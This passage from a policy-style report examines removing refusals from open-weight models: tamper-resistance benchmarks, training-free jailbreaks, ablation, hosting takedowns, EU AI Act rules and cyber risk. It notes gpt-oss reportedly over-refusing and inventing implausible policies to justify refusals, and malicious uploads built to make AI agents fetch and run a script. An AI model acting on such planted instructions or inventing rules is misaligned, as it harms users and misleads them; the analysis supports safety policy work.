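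Dahlgren and Muhamed used their tamper resistance integral to rank 11 models over 500-step attacks. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini came first with 0.358, although it had no special defence. The researchers suggest that its carefully made training data may explain this, which would fit the results of *Deep Ignorance*. A Llama 3 model trained to withstand disturbances to its internal states scored 0.321, and an ordinary Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, that difference is far too small to show that the defence helped.

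TAR came last with 0.145. Its average safety during the attacks was 0.917, which means that the model got about 8% of the biology questions right. A model that lacked the knowledge would score around 25% by guessing, so this one must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its capability of 0.144 on general questions also suggests this. The overall score multiplies safety by capability, so failing to answer did not earn the model a high score.

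Both test suites rely largely on fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, instead tested attacks that require no training. These attacks changed either the text a model received or its internal states. The study tried them on three models. SafeLM had learned safe behaviour during pre-training, another model had a safeguard meant to ruin it if someone fine-tuned it for harm, and the third was an ordinary 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Harmful responses rose substantially, even though the attacks required fewer resources than fine-tuning.

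*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, also from ICML, reports that attacks without training raised the success rate on three sets of harmful requests from under 10% to between 16% and 97% across several defended models. The lower end suggests that some defences still gave some protection. But anyone who tests a defence only against fine-tuning could easily release a model that an attacker can break with much less effort.

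### What can be locked in

Developers can keep some knowledge out of a model by filtering it out of the training data. To restore it, an attacker has to find the information and turn it into training data or prompts, and the model may still not learn to use it well. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering but has not worked for narrower scientific topics.

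This makes filtering better suited to biological weapons than to hacking. A programming assistant can do without most virology, but it needs knowledge of how software fails, which users can apply to repair a flaw or exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. Much of the recent concern about open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, is about hacking, where filtering may be least useful.

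Dispositions, such as refusing harmful requests, are harder to protect than knowledge, because an attacker who removes refusals doesn't have to supply any missing facts. Casper and colleagues report that filtering toxic text or examples of compliance out of training data has not produced durable safeguards, and SafeLM's results suggest that teaching safe behaviour from the start may not either. The tests measured harmful answers and hazardous knowledge, so they provide very little evidence about other dispositions, such as honesty or resistance to hijacking.

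A disposition might last if removing it also damaged abilities that the attacker needs. Ablation left the models trained on longer refusals less coherent, which hints at this. If fine-tuning had the same effect, an attacker would have to repair the model after breaking its refusals, and that might take more work than the attack itself. But fine-tuning can teach a model both to comply and to write coherently, so it could remove the refusals and repair the damage at the same time.

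## Would followers adopt a model whose safeguards they could not remove?

No safeguard built into a model's weights has held against every attack. If one did, most followers would probably still adopt the model, because they would never ask for what the safeguard blocks. Those who did want it could adopt the locked model and go without, stay with an older model or switch to a rival's. Their choice would depend largely on how much better the locked model was than the alternatives.

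### When a lock changes behaviour

The figures in this example are invented. Model A is worth $100 a month to anyone who uses it. Model B, from a rival developer, is less capable and worth $80 a month. Removing the refusals from either model costs the equivalent of $5 a month. A company that summarises invoices loses nothing to refusals, a novelist loses $15 a month, and a fraudster loses $60.

When every safeguard can be removed, all three choose model A, and the novelist and the fraudster remove its refusals. A's developer then adds a safeguard that nobody can remove.

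| Follower | Neither model locked | Only A locked | Both locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice company | A, worth $100 | A, worth $100 | A, worth $100 |
| Novelist | A without refusals, $95 | A with refusals, $85 | A with refusals, $85 |
| Fraudster | A without refusals, $95 | B without refusals, $75 | A with refusals, $40 |

The lock on A changes what the novelist does, since she would rather put up with refusals than write with a weaker model. The fraudster just moves to B. In general, someone who dislikes the refusals will still stay with the locked model if

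R < (V_A − V_B) + C_B

where R is what the refusals cost that person, V_A and V_B are the values of the two models, and C_B is the cost of removing B's refusals. Here the right-hand side is $20 + $5 = $25. If B catches up with A, it falls to $5 and the novelist leaves too. The lock then makes nobody accept refusals they would otherwise have removed, because people who lose less than $5 to refusals would never have paid to remove them. A lock can hold on to reluctant users only while its developer has a lead.

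Moving the fraudster to B still does some good, because he ends up with a less capable model. If every user had to pay to remove the lock themselves, it wouldn't have to be perfect. At $30 a month, he would still choose B. But one enthusiast can remove the lock and publish the result, so it has to withstand whoever is willing to spend the most on breaking it.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

An older version of the same model can take the place of B, as Stability AI found in 2022. That August, the company published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training pictures included pornography. For version 2.0, released in November, it filtered adult images out of the training data. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022) reports that the founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to block either images of children or pornographic images,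 because allowing both was a recipe for disaster.

Many users called this censorship. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* quotes a moderator of the online group Unstable Diffusion, who argued that nobody restricts what an artist can draw with a brush. Mostaque replied that people could restore the missing content by fine-tuning. The filter could therefore be undone, but that took work, and people already had the earlier version on their computers.

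*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counted the models that people had built on each version and shared on Civitai, the most prominent site for sexual image models. It found 37,075 models tagged as adult for the 1.x versions and 186 for the 2.x versions. Its ratios of adult to other models imply about 76,000 other models for 1.x and about 930 for 2.x. Nearly everyone on Civitai seems to have avoided version 2, because if the filter had driven away only the people who wanted pornography, we would expect many thousands of other models built on it.

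One reason is that the filter removed far more than pornography. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company released version 2.1, which still excluded adult content but removed fewer ordinary photographs. The count for 2.x includes version 2.1, so the change evidently didn't win users back.

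Some people may have left for reasons other than the filter, since version 2.0 also interpreted prompts differently and made it harder to imitate named artists or depict celebrities. Many of them stayed away for a long time. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports in its 2025 survey of image models that version 1.5 was downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. Stability AI released its next major model, SDXL, in July 2023, and 19,015 of the models built on it carry the adult tag. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company had gone back to training on adult images, though its technical report gave no details.

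### The decline of Phi

Microsoft's Phi models may be another case of people switching to other models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj compares the uncensored models published before and after 1 March 2025. Phi's share of these models fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, while Qwen's rose from 16.6% to 32.1% and Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. Microsoft kept releasing new versions of Phi, so Sokhansanj suspects that people had found its safeguards hard to remove, perhaps because its specialised training for reasoning had embedded them more deeply.

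Phi may also have been less popular in general. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded open models in each of seven size classes as of May 2026, and none is a Phi model. They also find that, from May 2025, Qwen accounted for at least 40% of new derivatives built for any purpose and Gemma for about 10%. Both families' shares of uncensored models are close to or below these figures, so general popularity could explain their rise even if their refusals are no easier to remove than other models'. The comparison is rough because Lambert and Brand leave out repackaged copies and Sokhansanj includes them.

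Sokhansanj's explanation has some support from the tamper-resistance ranking described earlier, in which Phi-3 Mini came first of 11 models. But that test measured resistance to training on hazardous biology, and a model could do well on it and still lose its refusals easily. A better test would divide Phi's share of uncensored models by its share of all derivatives, before and after March 2025. A falling ratio would suggest that people still used Phi but had trouble uncensoring it, while a steady ratio would suggest they had lost interest in the family. Nobody seems to have published Phi's share of all derivatives.

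### The reception of gpt-oss

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, after filtering hazardous biology out of their training data and giving them heavy safety training. Early reactions were split about evenly, according to VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models are highly varied and mixed*. On SpeechMap, which tests whether models comply with requests on disallowed or politically sensitive subjects, the larger model scored under 40%, near the bottom of comparable open models. A user quoted in *OpenAI's gpt-oss is already old news* complained that the models refused too much and sometimes invented implausible policies to justify refusing. One commentator predicted that nobody would train a good derivative of the models.

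The refusals didn't stop gpt-oss from becoming one of the most downloaded open models, whatever people on forums thought of them. Lambert and Brand report that by May 2026 the larger model had 37.8 million downloads, compared with 6.1 million for the runner-up in its size class. The smaller model also led its class, with 68.3 million. Six months after release, the larger model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model of its size had at the same age.

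People seem to have been less eager to build on gpt-oss. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* names five organisations whose models accounted for most fine-tuned versions in 2025, and OpenAI isn't among them. The safeguards may have put some people off, but so may the design. The larger model uses only about 5 billion of its 121 billion parameters for each token and stores its weights at low precision. Interconnects' *gpt-oss* predicted that this would make both models awkward for researchers and hobbyists, who prefer small, simpler models.

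The popularity of gpt-oss is weaker evidence than it seems that followers would adopt a model whose safeguards they couldn't remove, because gpt-oss isn't proven to have such safeguards. Its refusals come from ordinary safety training, and the study cited earlier found its data filtering ineffective. The case does show that a conspicuously cautious model can still be popular if it is good enough. According to Interconnects, capability is the main reason people adopt Chinese open models, and that fits the success of gpt-oss too.

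### Safeguards that few people notice

In the worked example, the invoice company accepts a safeguard it cannot remove because it loses nothing by doing so. The same would be true of nearly every follower if the safeguard only removed knowledge of biological weapons. In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The few followers who are virologists might notice the gap and choose another model.

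Pornography is a much more common request, and Stability AI's filter also made pictures worse for people who had never generated any. How many people notice a safeguard therefore depends partly on how precise it is. A filter that removes two harmless photographs for every pornographic one affects photographs in general.

Casper and colleagues found that filtering lasts best when it is broad, which makes it difficult to build a safeguard that is both precise and durable. The safeguard has to remove enough to be hard to undo, but not so much that most people miss what it removes. A safeguard against biological weapons may meet both conditions in a general-purpose assistant. One against hacking probably doesn't, because programmers are among the heaviest users of open models and would notice the loss.

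Users may also fail to notice a filter because it has little effect. Alibaba reported screening all the training data for its video generator, Wan 2.1, for sexual content. Yet Kamachee and colleagues traced 62% of the adult video models they counted on Civitai and an archive of the site to the Wan 2.x family, compared with 41% of the other video models there. Adoption alone therefore can't show that a developer has found a safeguard users will accept, since someone also has to check that the safeguard works.

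### Why a developer would add a lock

A safeguard that users cannot remove mostly benefits people who will never know about it, such as those a fraudster would otherwise have cheated. The developer has to do the research, and sometimes loses users and some of the model's abilities. Few developers seem keen to accept this. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed ten popular open-weight video generators and found that no developer's report mentioned fine-tuning or anti-tampering measures against sexual misuse. Some developers may have done more than they disclosed, since describing a safeguard invites criticism of it.

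Developers have some reasons to lock a model's safeguards. OpenAI gives one in the model card for gpt-oss, which warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the model once it is released. If that happens, the company can't take back the file, and it would share the blame for a disaster. A lock can also help a developer's reputation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* presents the company's safety testing as a step towards new standards for open-weight models, which is a useful claim to make to cautious corporate customers.

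That testing also shows why a developer might decide against a lock. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then comparing the result with other open and closed models. The comparison with open models makes sense for a single release, because an attacker who already has an equally dangerous model gains little from another. But if every developer reasons this way, each can point to the others' models and none will add a lock.

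Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They cite research finding that removing pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined people could still find it. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little skill, and a small obstacle might stop them. This is a good argument for obstacles that are hard to avoid, but no single developer controls access to open models the way a search engine controls the route most people take to pirated films. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a closer comparison, and people avoided its safeguards by keeping the version they had.

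Their stronger argument is that the first widely available models set habits and expectations for later ones. If Stability AI had filtered the data for its first version, its users would have had no unfiltered version to go back to. Similarly, safeguards that users cannot remove achieve the most on a model that is clearly ahead of the others. Its developer also takes the least risk in adding them, because users who dislike them would have to give up more by leaving.

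### What an agreement would need

Developers could avoid losing users to one another by all adding locks at the same time. In the worked example, locking both models reduces the value of the fraudster's best option from $75 to $40. But the agreement would have to include every developer whose models are close to the best, and many of those developers are Chinese. Lambert and Brand found that people built 70% of new derivatives on Chinese models in February 2026. Qwen alone had 153.6 million downloads that month, more than twice as many as the next eight major developers combined.

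The closest existing agreement of this kind has no Chinese members. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At least four of the six publish open-weight models. A Chinese state media report, *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (央广网, 2026), lists the commitments: internal controls, a team to run them, outside audits and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The companies will also monitor their models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and meet regularly to work out standards. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

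None of the listed commitments requires a company to make its published weights hard to alter. Participants in the meetings on standards could add such a requirement, and they would need to agree on which attacks the weights must withstand and for how long. Compliance would be easier to check than in most agreements between competitors, because anyone can download an open-weight model and attack it. A company could hardly hide from its rivals that its weights were easy to alter.

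What an agreement covered would matter as much as who joined it. A developer that broke an agreement on sexual content could expect many new users, but breaking one on biological weapons would attract hardly anyone, and no company would want to advertise it. Chinese and American developers are also more likely to agree about nerve gas than about erotica or politics.

Even a complete agreement would leave every model already published in circulation. A fraudster who only needs convincing emails might be content with today's models for years, as many people were with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Locks on future models would most restrict someone who wants help that no current open model can give, because that person would have no older model to fall back on.

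## Can hosting sites and laws limit uncensored models, and should they?

Developers can't yet build refusals that nobody can remove, so anyone who wants to limit uncensored models has to restrict where people share them or make some of them illegal. A hosting site can make these models harder to find, which will deter some casual users, but it can't recall downloaded copies or stop people from making their own. European and American law currently barely regulates uncensored language models. There is a good case for removing models that people build and advertise for crime or sexual abuse, and a much weaker one for removing every model that rarely refuses.

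### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It also bans all sexual material involving minors and anything unlawful, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an annotated copy on a site that archives companies' terms. Before uploading a model, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The company can remove a model or close the account behind it.

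None of these rules forbids removing refusals as such. On a strict reading, removing them breaches the duty to minimise risk, because it makes that kind of misuse easier. But Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored models, so it evidently doesn't read the duty that way.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still had another ablated GLM-5.3 on the site, with a claim that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models by other makers that were marketed for attacks, including versions of DeepSeek's models, also stayed up. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

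The name may explain the difference. A rule about what a model is designed for requires evidence of the maker's intentions, and a name is the easiest evidence to find. But the maker can change the name in a minute without changing the model's weights. The policy also allows the company to moderate other models case by case, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria. As a result, makers can't tell in advance which models will be acceptable, and outsiders can't tell whether the company is applying its rules consistently.

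Some models stay on Hugging Face even when their purpose is obvious. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the site's content policy. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises a test by AI Forensics in which seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nudes without any attempt to get around their safeguards. Staff can't inspect each of the site's more than 3 million models by hand, but searching for explicit file names would take little work.

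Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, may soon make these decisions. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promises to keep the site open to models "from every model builder". The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that the companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027. (The price in the title leaves out about $1 billion in shares for keeping staff.) The article also reports that Nvidia lists government restrictions on open-source AI and on Chinese models among the risks to the business. Nvidia has a reason to keep the site's rules loose, because it sells the chips that open models run on, but also a reason to avoid a scandal that might bring on such restrictions.

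### What a takedown can do

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is different. The earlier evidence on downloads supports this, since many people install whatever is easiest and a handful of accounts supply most downloads of uncensored models. Hugging Face could therefore make these models much less visible by acting against a few dozen accounts.

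After a takedown, anyone could still make a replacement from the original model. The automated tool can modify a small model in minutes, and Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep the tool available if sites start removing ablated models. Even an experienced team would spend about $1,200 to modify a model as large as GLM-5.3. Takedowns therefore add the most cost for the largest models, but people who can afford to run one usually either can afford to modify it or know someone who already has a modified copy.

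When a host removes models that people want to keep, users can upload them elsewhere, as happened with the image-model site Civitai. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would remove models that imitate real people. 404 Media reports that users organised on the chat service Discord to save these models and upload them to Hugging Face, where the publication counted about 5,000. Some users shared a program that transferred models in batches. Civitai had given the original uploaders a short period before the removal, which presumably made it easier to save the models. A sudden takedown would lose more models, though not those that people had already downloaded.

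Copies of a model can stay available after a hosting site disables the original, even when very few people want them. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five malicious repositories that Malspark discovered, at least four of which advertised uncensored or ablated models. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three were designed to get AI agents to fetch and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November 2026. On that date, Ollama's library still offered one of the files, and its page showed 173 downloads.

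This case also suggests that strict removal could leave people less protected from malicious code if they move to sites that don't scan for it. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that the site arranges for uploaded models to be scanned for such code and shows users the results, though the scans evidently don't keep out every malicious file.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

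The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company or person who develops a model and places it on the market. Providers must document their models, and if a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce serious dangers. Someone who removes a model's refusals would have these duties only if the law treated that person as the provider of a new model.

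The law firm Freshfields summarises the European Commission's test. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when

C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_mod is the number of calculations used for the modification and C_orig is the number used to train the original. A modifier who doesn't know C_orig and can't estimate it uses 10²⁵ in its place for a model with systemic risk, and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

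Refusal ablation falls far below these thresholds. Anthropic's team spent about 2,200 GPU-hours on GLM-5.3, including the trial and error. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ calculations per second throughout, the total was

2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.9 × 10²¹

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 400 times as much. Even the lower threshold, a third of 10²³, is about four times as much.

A regulator might still argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, however little computing it takes. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, leaves some room for this argument because it describes the test as case by case, although few current modifications are likely to reach the one-third mark. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room, since it explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use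 more than one third of the computing that trained the original model. On that reading, ablating a model does not make someone a provider.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on claims letters may use more computing than a hobbyist who removes all of its refusals, so a threshold low enough to cover the hobbyist would also cover the insurer. The amount of computing is a poor guide to whether someone has made an existing model more likely to comply with harmful requests, though it is a reasonable guide to whether they have built a more capable one.

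The original developer is easier to regulate. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk, so the developers of those models have to assess their dangers. To do that seriously, they would have to assume that someone will remove the refusals within days. OpenAI made a similar assumption when it tested a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss before release.

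### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such a system (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

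The ban clearly covers an app that undresses people in photographs, but it is less clear whether it covers a file of weights. The Act distinguishes an AI system from an AI model. A model is one component of a system, and people can't use it without something like a user interface. Someone who uploads only an image model's weights could argue that no system exists until another person builds one. Hugging Face could add that it merely stores what others place on the market. That defence looks weaker for the million applications people have shared there, because visitors can use many of them in a browser.

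Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not place systems on the EU market without adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Those examples suit a hosted service, but a person who downloads an image model can leave both out. If the ban covers downloadable models, their developers will need to know which safeguards count as adequate. The Commission's guidelines may clarify this, and the draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

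Regardless of the guidelines, the first part of the ban doesn't cover most of the models counted earlier, because it concerns realistic images, video, audio and similar material. An uncensored language model that writes erotic fiction or explains how to build a weapon doesn't produce any of these.

### American policy

The United States has no comparable law. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which major developers check new models for safety before releasing them. Sun Media reports that the framework doesn't apply to open-source models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into any model.

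In late April, the counterterrorism research centre NCITE demonstrated ablated models to House lawmakers. Representative Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that it was frightening how readily available such software was on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out in a report on WYSU that Hugging Face and GitHub, where people get the models and the tools, are not black markets. Restricting the supply would mean regulating two well-known American companies, which is legally much simpler than pursuing anonymous sellers.

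In criticizing Abliteration AI, the startup that sells access to an ablated GLM-5.3, Chris McGuire also objects that technology from American companies is helping people develop and run these models. A company that sells access has an address and a bank account, so a government could require it to keep records or check who its customers are, which it could not do for a model file on someone's laptop.

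### How much time the lag gives

The case for limits is stronger if open models soon gain abilities that only closed models had before. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the two on cybersecurity, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. Based on comparisons like these, the institute estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, though it gives the network tests less weight because there were fewer of them.

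CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity. It found the model's overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. The estimate is fairly solid for that model because two governments' separate tests agree.

Open models can also be cheaper to use. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but it cost $1.19, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

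UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers have equally capable models without the same safeguards. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview with that aim. Fasano and colleagues report that the chosen defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The extra time helps only if maintainers fix those vulnerabilities and users install the updates.

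Removing uncensored copies would add little to this preparation time of four months, or about 120 days. People published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, so even if every hosting site kept such versions offline for two weeks, defenders would have about 134 days. Attackers also might not wait for an uncensored version. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks with its safety training intact, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who saw people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could jailbreak it.

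For hacking, then, a short lag is mainly a reason to reconsider when developers should publish weights. Limits on uncensored versions matter more for requests that the original model reliably refuses, such as openly malicious ones.

### How much harm has there been?

George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said in November that advanced AI was available to anyone, "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Woodward called the models on Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, so Kurtz has a commercial interest in the warning that Woodward does not obviously share. Woodward also reportedly accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

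Actual attacks are harder to trace to uncensored models. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. This doesn't by itself show that the attackers used an uncensored model.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) revisited an argument he made earlier in October. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He would have expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

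A wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities followed, which people called Black October. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word for the expensive work ahead. He also discussed an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He pointed out that finding the flaw is only one step, because an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

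The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence of safety. Victims seldom learn which model an attacker used, and a month is little time for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to publish their findings. The vulnerabilities of Black October are equally weak evidence against open models, because defenders disclose flaws in order to fix them, and closed models find flaws too. Axios, citing a new disclosure site, reports Z.ai's claim that its own models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Determining whether GLM-5.3 has made attacks more common would require a count of successful attacks before and after its release, from investigators who could often identify the model.

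Refusals also hinder defenders, as they did Hugging Face's security team during the July break-in, which involved "tens of thousands of automated actions" according to Fortune (2026). An ordinary open model was enough for the team to get around the refusals.

### Who gets the unrestricted models?

Weidmann's broadest objection to limits, as he told NPR, is that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, makes the more moderate argument that the clearest reason to have open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power.

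Seger's argument doesn't require uncensored models. A small business or a foreign university that runs an open model with its refusals intact no longer depends on OpenAI or Anthropic, and no company can cut off its access. Weidmann's argument also depends on the claim that refusals themselves put ordinary people at a disadvantage. Some evidence supports this claim. Anthropic gives vetted organisations a model without the cybersecurity safeguards that apply to everyone else, and CAISI tested American models with their outer filters switched off. A Chinese dissident whose model won't discuss Tiananmen also has less information than the officials who set the rule.

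But refusals can also restrain the powerful. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers to arrest opponents and officials to falsify records, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems take over that work, the plotters need fewer people. A model that refuses to plan the arrests or forge the election results would then be one of the remaining obstacles, and training it not to refuse would remove that obstacle.

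Giving everyone an uncensored model wouldn't cancel this out, and it could leave the weak further behind, because these models are most useful to those with the most computing power and control over other systems. A citizen might run one small model on a laptop, while a ministry could run thousands of copies of a large one and connect them to police records and surveillance cameras.

Weidmann has a point here, because hosting rules don't stop governments or large companies from using uncensored models. They don't need to find one on Hugging Face when they can pay their own engineers to make one. A ban on sharing such models would mostly restrict people who can't do that. To keep refusals in place where they might stop an abuse of power, a country would need rules for the institutions that use AI. A parliament could, for example, require the army's models to refuse plainly unlawful orders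 and let independent inspectors test them without notice. The inspectors would need access to the copies in use, since a ministry could show them the original and run an ablated version.

### A narrower limit

The selective edit of Kimi K2 suggests that people can technically customise models while keeping some safeguards, as Andrew Arditi hopes they will, though the method is still imprecise. Catherine Flick, an ethics professor, points out that nobody can control a model once it has been released. This is a reason for sites to check models before publishing them rather than wait for complaints.

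Hugging Face could base such a check on what a model does instead of what its maker calls it. The company could send the same requests to the most popular modified models and to the originals, then compare the answers. A model that writes violent fiction but still refuses to help with nerve gas would stay up. If a model helps with both, the company could limit it to verified accounts or remove it. Makers might train their models to pass the test and publish instructions for undoing that training, so the company would have to keep the requests secret and change them regularly.

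Choosing the requests would give Hugging Face, and perhaps soon Nvidia, the kind of authority over acceptable speech that Weidmann objects to. The objection is strong for erotica and politics, where lawful users disagree and where most of the advertised demand seems to be. It is much weaker for child sexual abuse material and weapons capable of mass killing, because very few people have a legitimate need for help with either, and those who do can apply for access through an employer or laboratory.
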